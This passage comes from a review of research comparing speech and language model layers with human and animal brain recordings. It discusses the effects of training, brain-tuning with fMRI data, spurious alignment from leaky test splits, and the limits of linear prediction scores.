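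Before this training, WavLM-base-plus was the only one of the nine models whose intrinsic dimension had no significant relation to its brain scores. Cheng and colleagues found that low-level similarity to the auditory cortex drove those scores. WavLM-base-plus is close in size and design to the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models in the EEG studies, so intrinsic dimension may explain little about their layer profiles, particularly when much of the EEG signal comes from the auditory cortex.

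### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the explanations one at a time by recording the same Danish listeners in several conditions and analysing all the recordings in the same way. In the baseline, the listeners could hear a single Danish speaker, and the model could be a HuBERT trained on 960 hours of Danish. Each test would change one factor from this baseline.

| Explanation | Change from the baseline | Result that would support it |
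|---|---|---|
| EEG mainly follows the sound | Add energy and onsets to the regression for every layer | Early layers lose ground to late ones |
| The training target removes useful information from late layers | Train the same architecture on the same speech with another target | The drop in the last layers changes |
| The training language or amount of speech is unsuitable | Train on 960 hours of English or, separately, 65 hours of Danish | Late layers lose more than early ones |
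| The listener ignores the speech or hears a mixture | Add a second speaker and predict the EEG from each voice | Late layers lose more than early ones, for the ignored voice only or for both |
| The regression favours some layers | Change the number of components or the method for choosing $\lambda$ | The best layer changes although the network and recordings do not |

Millet and colleagues have already used part of this design with fMRI. In *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022), they trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on different speech datasets, with both a self-supervised and a supervised objective.

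The main result for each listener should be the difference between the average scores of early and late layers, with the two groups chosen before the analysis. This difference is more reliable than the position of the best-scoring layer, which can move when scores change by only a few thousandths. Repeating some passages would also provide a noise ceiling for each condition, since a second voice adds activity that a model of the first voice cannot predict.

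Some factors may matter only in combination. For example, a mismatch in language could lower the scores of late layers when the listener attends to a voice but have little effect when the listener ignores it, because the brain's response to the words of an ignored voice is already weak. Researchers would therefore need to test the most plausible combinations as well as the individual factors.

Researchers could test some explanations for the early peak with the existing Danish data. They could add energy and onsets to the regression for each HuBERT layer, and repeat the analysis with different numbers of components. They could also run the second-round HuBERT model on the same audiobooks to see whether the version of the network explains the peak.

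## How does a model's training change its match with the brain?

Training a speech model improves its match with the brain, but an untrained network with the same architecture already gets about three-quarters of the trained model's average fMRI score. Training the model further on brain recordings improves the match again, mainly in the brain's language areas and the model's late layers.

If researchers train the same architecture in two ways and test the same layer on the same recordings, any difference in scores must come from the training. Comparing layers within one trained network cannot isolate a cause in this way, because several properties change together. Between layers 3 and 9, these include the information about phonemes, the stretch of sound that each frame draws on and the number of directions in which the features vary. Any of them could explain why one layer predicts better.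 When the training is varied, it can still be unclear which of its effects matters, especially if the two versions differ in more than one respect. The Danish and English HuBERT models in Alickovic and colleagues' study, for example, differed in both the language and the amount of speech.

### What an untrained network predicts

An untrained network has random weights, but it still filters the sound, applies non-linear steps and combines neighbouring moments. This produces hundreds of summaries of the sound. Some happen to follow its loudness or the energy in some frequency range, and a regression can combine these to predict brain activity.

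Millet and King (2021), in *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech*, used a speech network to predict fMRI recordings of 102 Dutch speakers who each heard 60 unrelated sentences. The network had three convolutional layers, a recurrent layer and an output layer. Even with random weights, it improved on predictions from a spectrogram. The first layers improved predictions most around the auditory cortex, while the deepest layers did so in a wider set of areas. Millet and King concluded that the architecture alone produces an ordering like the brain's.

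Tuckute and colleagues found no such ordering in networks with shuffled weights. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Millet and King added the layers to one regression in order of depth, which credited an early layer with everything it shared with later ones. Tuckute and colleagues tested each stage separately.

When Millet and King trained their network to transcribe Dutch, the scores of all layers except the first improved. A network trained on everyday sounds had a similar average score, but it predicted the primary and secondary auditory cortex better, while the Dutch-trained network did better at the temporo-parietal junction, which is involved in later stages of speech processing.

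Training on Bengali helped less than training on Dutch or English, which the researchers attribute to Bengali's more distant speech sounds. But the Bengali network may simply have learned less, since it got 85% of words wrong on its own task, compared with 78% for the English network and 59% for the Dutch one. However, the English network predicted brain responses about as well as the Dutch one despite its much higher error rate.

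### Non-speech, foreign speech and native speech

*Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) applied the same idea to wav2vec 2.0 with a much larger sample. Millet and colleagues combined fMRI recordings of 412 people who listened to audiobooks in their native language (351 English, 33 Mandarin and 28 French speakers). They trained separate versions of the 12-block model from scratch, each on about 600 hours of English, French or Mandarin speech, or of sounds without human voices. They chose 600 hours because it is roughly what an infant might hear while learning a language.

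Averaged over the whole cortex, the prediction scores rose in three steps:

- from the untrained model to the one trained on non-speech sounds, by 0.006
- from non-speech sounds to a foreign language, by 0.002
- from a foreign language to the listener's own, by another 0.002

All three differences were highly significant, so they were consistent across listeners, though not necessarily large. More than half of the total gain came from training on sounds without speech.

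The table gives the scores for English speakers in the larger dataset as percentages of the noise ceiling, an estimate of how well other listeners' brain activity predicts a person's own. The superior temporal sulcus is the groove below the STG.

| Training of wav2vec 2.0 | Whole cortex | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal sulcus | Inferior frontal gyrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 66.9% | 21.8% | 15.9% |
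| Non-speech sounds | 16.4% | 71.0% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Foreign speech | 17.6% | 73.0% | 29.1% | 21.0% |
| Native speech, with phoneme labels | 18.3% | 74.2% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
| Native speech, self-supervised | 18.8% | 74.4% | 31.3% | 22.8% |

The untrained model reached 90% of the native model's score in Heschl's gyrus and about 70% in the other two areas. Training therefore matters more outside the early auditory cortex. Researchers can infer little about what a network has learned from a high score in Heschl's gyrus unless they compare it with an untrained version's score.

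Whole-cortex averages make the effect of training look small because they include many voxels that hardly respond to speech. The average noise ceiling was only 0.117. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) found a much larger average difference between trained and untrained networks, 0.107, but it used electrodes inside the brain, kept only those whose responses the networks could predict, and tested vision and language networks instead of speech models.

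The native-language advantage could also appear if the English recordings were better training material, because about 85% of the listeners were English speakers. The average therefore mostly compares an English-trained model with French- and Mandarin-trained ones. However, a separate test of the models supports an effect of language. The French and English models were each better at telling speech sounds apart in the language they were trained on, and 386 French and English speakers who took a similar test were better in their native language.

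### Training with labels, and the layer profile

Millet and colleagues also trained the same architecture to identify phonemes from labelled speech. The self-supervised version predicted brain activity slightly better, by 0.002. Li and colleagues likewise found that unsupervised speech models predicted responses in the auditory system at least as well as supervised ones.

The two kinds of training had a clearer effect on where the network represented words. Information about words and sentences was easiest to read from layer 14 of the self-supervised English model and layer 18 of the supervised one, counting the seven convolutional and 12 transformer layers together. The training objective can thus move this information towards the end of a network without changing the overall brain score much. This may help explain why Whisper, which learns from transcripts, often predicts EEG best from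 its last layers.

In the self-supervised model, the transformer layers predicted brain activity better than the convolutional ones. The first transformer layers best predicted Heschl's gyrus, while deeper ones best predicted the superior temporal sulcus and the inferior frontal gyrus. This ordering is stronger than in Vaidya and colleagues' 2022 fMRI study, where an upper-middle layer gave the best predictions even within auditory cortex.

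The map of best layers depends on an unusual way of averaging across listeners. If $k_s$ is the best layer for listener $s$, $N$ the number of listeners and $K = 19$ the number of layers, the average is the angle of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \exp\left(\frac{2\pi i\, k_s}{K+1}\right)$$

This method places the layers around a clock face with 20 positions. If layer 2 is best for half the listeners and layer 18 for the other half, the ordinary average is 10, but the average on the clock face is 0, midway between 18 and 2. Millet and colleagues used this method because ordinary averages pull noisy voxels, whose best layers are scattered, towards the middle of the network. But the method treats the first and last layers as neighbours, so the map is hard to interpret wherever the best layer differs between listeners.

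### A network that keeps learning during the experiment

All these models had fixed weights during the test, whereas a brain can change as it hears new sounds. Orhan, Boubenec and King (2022), in *Don't stop the training*, tested whether a network whose weights also keep changing would match the brain better. They used brain recordings from two ferrets that heard 320 ten-second sounds, including speech, music and ferret calls. The recording method, functional ultrasound, measures changes in blood volume, so it is slow, like fMRI.

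The researchers took a wav2vec 2.0 model that had been trained on 960 hours of speech and played it the sounds in the order the ferrets had heard them. After each sound, they updated the model's weights using its usual self-supervised task. They predicted the brain responses from only the seven convolutional layers, because the transformer layers can use sound that comes later.

| Model | Ferret 1 | Ferret 2 |
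|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.0212 | 0.0173 |
| Updated after each sound, in the ferret's order | 0.0265 | 0.0237 |
| Updated after each sound, in a different order | 0.0209 | 0.0171 |
| Fixed weights, after training on all the sounds | 0.0139 | 0.0103 |

Updating the model in the right order raised the scores by 25% and 37%. The last two rows show that the gain did not come only from learning these particular sounds. Orhan and colleagues take the result as evidence that the network and the auditory cortex share a learning mechanism.

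Slow drift could also explain this result. The model's weights move a little after every sound, so its features carry some information about how far the session has progressed. The ferret's responses may also change gradually, for example because it gets tired. A regression could use the first drift to predict the second, even if the two had nothing to do with learning from sounds. The control for order does not rule this out, because changing the order would also stop the drifts from lining up. A simple test would be to add each sound's position in the session to the regression for the fixed model.

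If brain responses do depend on earlier sounds, noise ceilings based on repeated presentations also have a problem, because they count every difference between repetitions as noise, including differences that a model could in principle predict.

### How brain-tuning works

Brain-tuning uses brain recordings as the training target. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, applied it to the base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and to a Whisper encoder of similar size. The fMRI recordings came from eight people who each listened to 27 stories, 6.4 hours in total. The procedure, which they repeated for every person, was as follows:

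1. Match each fMRI scan with the audio that came before it, to allow for the slow blood response.
2. Run the audio through the network, average the output over time, and add a linear layer that predicts the activity of every voxel.
3. Calculate the squared difference between the predicted and measured activity.
4. Adjust the linear layer and the transformer layers to reduce this error, while the convolutional layers stay fixed.
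5. Repeat on 24 of the stories until the error on two others stops improving.
6. Fit new encoding models to the tuned network's layers and test them on the remaining story.

For a batch of $B$ scans, with measured activity $R_b$ and predicted activity $\hat{R}_b$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \lVert R_b - \hat{R}_b \rVert^2$$

The researchers used only voxels with a high noise ceiling, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person. Most were in late language regions, such as the inferior frontal and angular gyri, because these regions are much larger than auditory cortex.

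Brain-tuning raised the scores of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in the late language regions by about 30%. It did not significantly change Whisper's score there, or any model's score in the primary auditory cortex.

Several controls help identify why tuning on fMRI data raises brain scores. Moussa and colleagues tuned the models on fMRI data shuffled in blocks, so that the scans no longer matched the audio. This lowered the brain scores, so the gain depends on the correct pairing of sound and response. Replacing the fMRI data with the internal features of a larger Whisper model also lowered the scores in the language regions. A later study, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), continued wav2vec 2.0's ordinary self-supervised training on the story audio. The model's brain scores did not improve, so more training on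 speech does not explain the gain.

### Less reliance on low-level features

Moussa and colleagues also repeated Oota and colleagues' test of removing low-level features from the network's output. If $B_o$ is the original brain score and $B_r$ the score after removal, the impact of the removed features is

$$100 \times \frac{B_o - B_r}{B_o}$$

Brain-tuning reduced this impact in the late language regions for all three models, including Whisper. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 0.10 before the low-level features are removed and 0.02 after, an impact of 80%. If tuning raises these scores to 0.13 and 0.05, the impact falls to 62%. The full gain of 0.03 remains after the removal, so the low-level features cannot account for it. Whisper's total score hardly changed, so its lower impact means that more of that score remained after the removal.

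It is less certain that the gain comes from meaning. The tuned models improved most at identifying which phonemes a clip contains and at distinguishing three types of sentence designed to cover different ranges of speech sounds. The researchers treat these tasks as partly semantic because training on features from text models also improved performance on them, but neither task requires understanding the words. A more direct test compared distances between the network's representations of words. In the late layers, brain-tuning brought words with similar meanings closer together relative to words that sound alike.

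### What happens to each layer

*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) repeated these tests layer by layer. Tuning shifted the best predictors of the late language regions from the upper-middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to the final layers. For the primary auditory cortex, the middle layers remained the best predictors, and the later layers became slightly worse.

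Probing showed a similar change. Early and middle layers remained best for a simple summary of the sound spectrum, but the best layers for phonemes and sentence types moved from the upper middle to the end. The profile for recognising single words hardly changed.

The researchers describe the result as a more brain-like hierarchy. But they attached the training target to the network's final output, so the last layers had to produce whatever helped to predict the fMRI signal, most of which came from language regions. Any target that depends on speech sounds and words might have moved information about them towards the last layers, as phoneme labels did in Millet and colleagues' supervised model. A layer-by-layer comparison with models tuned on text features would help to separate the effect of brain data from the effect of the target's position.

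Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *BrainWavLM*, attached the target to layer 9 of WavLM instead. They had 18 to 20 hours of fMRI data from each of three people. To avoid overfitting, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + UV$$

Here $U$ has only four columns and $V$ only four rows, so their product has far fewer adjustable numbers than $W$. The corrections contained 166,000 weights in total, compared with 68 million fixed ones. The linear layer that predicts the voxels had another 8.5 to 9.9 million. Their loss rewarded a high correlation between the predicted and measured patterns of activity across voxels at each moment:

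$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{corr}(R_t, \hat{R}_t)$$

The average score across the cortex rose by 12.5%. As a control, Vattikonda and colleagues tuned WavLM to reproduce the features that LLaMA, a large text model, computes from transcripts of the same stories. This raised the brain score by 11.1%. Cheng and colleagues also found that both kinds of tuning improve WavLM's brain scores. Most of the benefit may therefore come from information about words that a text model can also supply.

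Early auditory cortex was an exception, as its scores fell after tuning on the whole cortex. Auditory voxels made up only about 2 to 3% of the total, so they had little influence on the loss. When the researchers tuned WavLM on auditory cortex alone, its average score there rose by 5.5%, compared with 4% after whole-cortex tuning. Outside auditory cortex, the gain was 11%, compared with 13% after whole-cortex tuning. Brain-tuning therefore doesn't have to worsen predictions for early auditory areas.

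The choice of voxels for tuning also changed what information the layers contained. After tuning on the whole cortex, the later layers had less acoustic information and much more information about word meaning, measured with GloVe. Tuning on auditory cortex alone increased acoustic information in the middle layers.

### Transfer to other people

Vattikonda and colleagues tuned each model on one person and tested it on the other two, where the scores were still at least 7% higher than those of the original WavLM. They fitted a new regression for each person, so only the network's features had to transfer. This suggests that the models learned more than one person's peculiarities or patterns in the noise.

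Moussa and Toneva trained a single model on fMRI data from three people. They mapped everyone's voxels onto a common brain surface and updated the model on each person's response to the same audio in turn. In people whose data they had not used for tuning, the new model needed about a fifth of the usual fMRI data to match the original model's best score. Models tuned on one person needed about twice as much data as the new model. With all the data, the gain in language regions was up to 50%.

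These scores are averages over the upper-middle layers, so they do not show how much the best layer improved. The tuned model also predicted the brain responses of 16 new people listening to a new story better than the original model did. This makes it unlikely that brain-tuning mainly teaches the network about particular people or stories.

### From slow fMRI to fast ECoG

A stricter test is to change how brain activity is measured. In *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) tuned WavLM on fMRI scans taken every two seconds. They used the tuned model's layer 9 to predict ECoG activity, sampled 20 times a second, in nine other people who heard a different audio recording. The tuned models predicted this activity better on average than the untuned model, with the largest gains in auditory cortex.

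fMRI scans taken every two seconds cannot capture fluctuations faster than 0.25 Hz, or one cycle every four seconds. Tuning reduced the power of the prediction error by 1.16% below this limit and by 0.602% above it. The second reduction is small, but it shows that tuning also helps predict changes in brain activity that were too fast for the fMRI data to capture.

This is possible because the fMRI signal adds up responses to many brief events. If an area responds strongly to a certain speech sound, the signal depends on how often that sound occurred in the last few seconds. To predict the signal, a network has to detect the individual sounds, and the features that detect them can also predict brain recordings with finer time resolution.

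Vaidya and colleagues halved the fMRI signal's time resolution before tuning, and the ECoG scores did not drop significantly. Most of the usable fMRI signal was already slower than 0.1 Hz. The gains grew with the logarithm of the number of stories in the fMRI data, so each doubling added a similar amount.

The large gain in auditory cortex is surprising, since whole-cortex tuning had lowered the fMRI scores in early auditory areas. The ECoG regression used one time lag at a time, which may have favoured features that summarise the recent past. The researchers did not compare fMRI with other tuning targets, such as phonemes or text features, so the improvement may not require brain data.

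None of these brain-tuning studies predicted EEG. Tuning on fMRI mainly helps late layers predict responses in language regions, so its effect on how well each layer predicts EEG would depend on how much those regions contribute to the scalp signal.

### Does brain-tuning reveal what the original match rested on?

Brain-tuning shows that brain recordings can teach a network something useful that its original training did not. The results with shuffled data, extra training on audio and transfer to new people all support this. The tuned network still receives only sound, but it transforms that sound differently, including which words it represents as similar. This changes what a linear regression can extract from a layer.

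This does not show that the original network's match depended on the same information. In the earlier formula $r^2 = Ap + Bq$, a layer predicts a fraction $p$ of the acoustic response and $q$ of the lexical one. If $A$ and $B$ are both 0.02, the two networks in the table have equal scores before tuning and equal scores after it.

| Network | $p$ | $q$ before tuning | $q$ after tuning | Score before | Score after | Acoustic share of the original $r^2$ |
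|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 89% |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 44% |

The first network's original match came almost entirely from sound, while more than half of the second's came from words. Both networks gained the same 20% from tuning, so the gain doesn't reveal this difference. To find out what the original match depended on, researchers have to remove something, such as features from a layer or a kind of sound from the training data.

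In Millet and colleagues' comparison, an untrained network reached about three-quarters of the native model's average score, and a network trained on something other than the listener's language reached about 94%. But matching part of the native model's score does not prove that the networks make those predictions in the same way. An untrained network may predict a response from loudness, while a trained one predicts the same response from phonemes that tend to be loud. Researchers can test for this with variance partitioning between the two networks.

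## What can a brain prediction score show about what a network has learned?

A high prediction score shows that a layer contains information about speech that is also in the brain signal, in a form that a linear regression can use. It does not show that the network organises speech as the brain does or computes its features through the same steps, which other experiments would have to test.

### Four claims about a layer and the brain

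The claims in the table become stronger from top to bottom.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does the usual experiment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The layer contains information that is also in the brain signal | Any method that predicts new brain recordings from the layer | Yes |
| This information is linearly readable from the layer | A linear regression that predicts new brain recordings | Yes |
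| The layer organises the information as the brain does | A match that holds in both directions, or without reweighting the features, and is about as close as the match between two brains | No |
| The network computes the information as the brain does | Similar intermediate steps, and similar effects when researchers disturb the network and the brain | No |

Shared information between a layer and the brain is weak evidence that the network has learned anything, because the raw recording already contains all the information a listener can get from the sound. A flexible enough method could predict brain activity from the recording without any speech model. Linear prediction is more informative, because a layer that predicts the auditory cortex well through linear regression must already contain useful non-linear transformations of the sound.

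The regression can reweight the features, so its prediction score reveals little about how the layer organises them. Two layers could predict the EEG equally well even if most of the variance in one came from phonemes and most of the variance in the other came from the speaker's voice. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a stricter test, which maps responses in both directions between the model and the brain, as researchers would when comparing two animals. EEG is poorly suited to this test because a few dozen electrodes that record overlapping mixtures of activity could not predict most of a layer's 768 features, however similar the network and the brain were.

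Another test of organisation uses the relations between brain areas. Each region of the visual cortex has a characteristic pattern of similarity to the other regions, which is very stable across people. A layer that truly resembles a region should have the same pattern. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), even top-ranked vision models often failed this test, and models that matched a region equally well on ordinary measures differed sharply on this one.

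Claims about computation are even harder to support. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system solves (the computational level) and the representations and steps it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). Two systems can solve the same task through different steps, and researchers have to intervene to find out whether the steps are the same. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from vision, where researchers used networks to generate images that should drive neurons in a chosen way. Networks that predicted the neurons' responses well did not always succeed at controlling them.

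### Two systems that follow the same sound

An ordinary speech model's activity is correlated with a listener's brain activity only because both respond to the same recording. Either one can help to predict the other even if they respond to different properties of the sound, because the properties of natural speech are correlated. For example, vowels tend to be louder than consonants.

Suppose that a brain response follows only loudness, and that a layer represents only whether the current sound is a vowel. If these two properties have a correlation of $\rho$, and the noise in the recording is unrelated to either, the layer's prediction score is

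$$r = \rho\, r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the noise ceiling. With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.1, the score is 0.06. This is higher than the average score of any HuBERT layer in the Danish experiment, although the layer and the brain represent different things.

*Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?* (2023) shows how similar the brain predictions of two very different networks can be. Sixteen patients with ECoG electrodes listened to 599 English sentences. The researchers predicted activity at 822 electrodes from wav2vec 2.0, which received the audio, and from GPT-2, which received only the transcript. Both networks predicted activity in the auditory cortex better than a spectrogram did. In that region, the two networks' predictions shared nearly 50% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.7.

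GPT-2 had no access to the sound, so it cannot have processed sound as the auditory cortex does. Some of the overlap may come from how the data were prepared. The researchers repeated each word's GPT-2 features for as long as the word lasted, so the regression had information about word timing.

They then used canonical correlation analysis to separate what the two networks shared from what was specific to each. The 50 most strongly shared components accounted for most of GPT-2's success in predicting brain activity. Wav2vec 2.0's remaining components still predicted brain activity fairly well, while GPT-2's added little. They conclude that the shared information mainly concerns context, and to a lesser extent the meaning or sound of single words. But they derived their measure of context from GPT-2, so it was likely to resemble the shared components more closely than their measures of sound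 (a spectrogram) and word meaning (GloVe) did.

### Simple explanations for language models' scores

A common cause can be much simpler than speech sounds or word meanings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of recordings behind an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. Ten people had read short passages in an fMRI scanner, five had read sentences during ECoG recordings, and five had listened to stories in an fMRI scanner. Of the 43 models in the 2021 study, GPT2-XL, a large version of GPT-2, predicted the recordings best.

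That study had randomly assigned individual samples to the training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both. To show the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no language. It gave similar features to moments close together in a passage, sentence or story, and unrelated features to moments from different ones. With random assignment, this baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passage data, over half in the sentence data and nearly all in the story data. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the baseline scored zero.

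A faulty test can also reverse which layers appear to predict best. In the passage data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers did best with random assignment, and its middle layers did best with whole passages held out. Across the 48 layers, the layer scores from the two tests had a correlation of between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the features of the words in a sentence.

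Holding out whole passages still left some simple explanations. Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline from the number of words per sample and each sample's position in its passage, sentence or story. This baseline accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the sentence data and nearly all of it in the story data. In the passage data, it accounted for over 85% when combined with GloVe, which represents each word the same way regardless of context. For an untrained GPT2-XL, this baseline alone accounted for more than 98% of the explained variance in all three datasets.

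These simple baselines may predict complex brain responses. At many of the ECoG electrodes, activity rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of a sentence. Word position predicts this rise, and so does any network whose features change with position. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such responses reflect position itself or linguistic content that changes with it. The datasets are also small, which makes it hard to detect a modest contribution from GPT2-XL.

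Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had assigned samples at random. The speech-model studies by Anderson and colleagues and by Shimizu and colleagues also kept long stretches of recording together. Scores from both studies could still depend on simple properties such as pauses and speech rate, so Shimizu and colleagues' comparison with known speech features is useful.

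### Predicting brain activity before a word begins

Some researchers have used encoding models to argue that the brain predicts upcoming words. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues reported that a word's features could predict ECoG activity up to two seconds before the word began. These predictions were more accurate for words that were easy to guess from context. Both results would make sense if the listener's brain activated the word in advance.

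In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) found both effects in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then repeated the analysis with the sound of the stories in place of the brain recordings. A word's features also predicted the sound before the word began, and did so better when the word was easy to guess. A sound recording makes no predictions, so these effects do not require prediction in the brain.

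This happens because neighbouring words depend on one another. If the current word is "Holmes", the previous word was probably "Sherlock". A regression can learn this and use the features of "Holmes" to predict the sound of "Sherlock", or the brain's response to it.

Researchers had tried to correct for such dependencies. One method removes word pairs that occur more than once. Another uses a regression to remove everything in a word's features that the previous word's features can predict. Schönmann and colleagues found that after this second correction, a word's features no longer predicted those of the previous word but still predicted the preceding sound. The features still identified the current word, so a regression could learn from the recording which sounds usually came before it.

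Further support comes from a second dataset, MEG recordings of 27 people who listened to computer-generated speech with fewer acoustic links between words. In this dataset, the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain recordings.

Schönmann and colleagues suggest using the sound as a benchmark, so that only brain activity that is easier to predict than the sound would count as evidence of prediction in the brain. They do not conclude that the brain makes no predictions. The same caution applies to speech models, because in a network whose self-attention runs in both directions, each frame already contains information from earlier and later sound. A good prediction at an early time lag is therefore weak evidence of what the listener expected.

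### Why do models predict the brain at all?

Language models such as GPT-2 learn by predicting the next word. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also learns by predicting its input and correcting its errors. The shared objective could explain why the networks predict brain activity so well.

Several findings fit this explanation. The brain responds differently to expected and unexpected words. In many studies, language models that are better at predicting words are also better at predicting brain activity. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, improved their predictions of fMRI recordings from 304 listeners by adding features of upcoming words to those of a language model.

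*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) offers another explanation. To predict words well, a network has to learn features that are useful for many language tasks, and some of these features also help predict brain responses. A network might learn similar features from any other sufficiently demanding task.

Antonello and Huth compared 97 sets of features from language models, translation networks and other systems, using fMRI recordings of five people who listened to stories. Feature sets that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity, with a correlation of 0.85, in line with earlier studies. But a set's general usefulness, measured by how well it predicted the other 96 sets, correlated with brain prediction about as strongly, at 0.86. Antonello and Huth also measured how well each set predicted the features of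 a network that translates English into German, and this had a correlation of 0.78 with brain prediction. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so this correlation does not show that their brains were translating the stories.

Comparing the layers of GPT-2 is a more direct test. The last of the small version's 12 layers is the best at predicting the next word, but layer 9 predicted brain activity best. Antonello and Huth used variance partitioning to check whether the last layer was better in some parts of the brain, and found that it explained no significant variance beyond layer 9 anywhere in the cortex.

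A supporter of predictive coding can reply that the brain may predict ideas instead of exact words, and that middle layers may represent these ideas better than the last layer does. fMRI could also miss brief predictions, since it took only one scan every two seconds. Antonello and Huth accept that both are possible. They regard their results as evidence against using prediction scores to support predictive coding, not against the theory itself, and they ask its supporters to specify what result would contradict it.

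Their own explanation has a similar weakness. The correlation with general usefulness was not significantly higher than the one with next-word prediction, and it is no better evidence of a cause. "General features" also describes almost any successful network.

Later studies have not settled the dispute. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2026) compared 630 language and vision models with fMRI recordings of people looking at pictures and found that models with better performance also matched the brain more closely. This would be expected if capable learners find similar features, but better performance could also come with better prediction. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the match with the brain was specific to models trained on human language, so the features cannot be ones that training on any kind of data would produce.

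Cheng and colleagues argue that language models first build rich features and then narrow them to a prediction, which would explain why middle layers match the brain best. They cite the link between intrinsic dimension and brain scores. But *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), which used Chinese, English and French, found that neither intrinsic dimension nor next-word prediction error tracked how brain scores varied across layers. The evidence against next-word prediction as the reason a particular layer matches best is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

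Self-supervised speech models are another reason to treat a good prediction score as a poor guide to the task that a network, or a brain, has learned to perform. Wav2vec 2.0 learns to identify hidden sound from what comes before and after it, which a listener could not do in real time. When Millet and colleagues trained it on phoneme labels instead, its prediction scores were almost the same.

### The layer's geometry

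Ridge regression does not extract all the information in a layer equally well. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023), by Canatar, Feather and colleagues, describes how the expected error depends on a layer's geometry, meaning how its variance is spread over different directions. The error is a sum over these directions:

$$E = \sum_i W_i E_i$$

$W_i$ is the amount of the brain response that lies along direction $i$ of the layer, and $E_i$ is the regression's error per unit of that response. For a given layer and amount of data, $E_i$ is smallest in the directions along which the layer varies most. A layer therefore has an advantage if the brain response lies along those directions.

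Suppose a brain response consists of equal and uncorrelated parts that follow loudness and pitch, and two layers contain both properties. In one layer, both vary strongly, and ridge regression keeps 91% of each. In the other, pitch varies so little that the regression keeps only 9% of it. Leaving aside noise, the first layer's prediction has a correlation of 1 with the response, and the second layer's has a correlation of

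$$\frac{0.91 + 0.09}{\sqrt{2\,(0.91^2 + 0.09^2)}} \approx 0.77$$

This would turn a score of 0.054 into 0.042, although both layers contain the same information. A weaker penalty would recover more of the pitch but also let more noise into the weights. A peak in the layer profile may therefore mark the layer where a property takes up the most variance, which isn't necessarily the layer where the network first computes it.

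*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) argues that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a good model of the brain, and tried to maximise prediction scores instead. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people make it their target. Schaeffer and colleagues begin with a case in which the most predictive models contradicted key properties of the neural circuit. In their view, much of the work that pursued high scores has rediscovered general properties of linear regression.

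In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Cueva and colleagues (2024) adjusted synthetic datasets to make them more similar to neural recordings from five experiments on nonhuman primates. Linear regression and CKA could give high similarity scores even when the synthetic data lacked the variables that mattered for the animals' task.

Geometry is not the whole explanation, however, since Cheng and colleagues' random features predicted fMRI poorly even when their intrinsic dimension was high.

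### Sounds that a network cannot tell apart

A mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light, although the two are physically different. Such stimuli are called metamers, and they show which differences a system ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

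*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, an earlier paper from the same group, describes the method. The researchers choose a layer and a natural sound, such as a recording of speech. They then start from noise and adjust it in small steps until the layer's response nearly matches its response to the natural sound. Each later layer receives only the output of the one before, so the later layers also respond almost identically to the two sounds.

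If the layer discarded only differences that people also ignore, listeners would recognise the same speech in both sounds. But people could not recognise many of the metamers. Changing the networks' architecture and training tasks made more of them recognisable, so the test can also help researchers improve a model.

Ordinary prediction scores would not reveal this difference, because people in these experiments hear only natural speech. In natural speech, the properties that a layer represents usually occur together with the ones it ignores. The metamers separate the two by keeping everything that the layer represents and changing the rest.

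### What prediction scores are useful for

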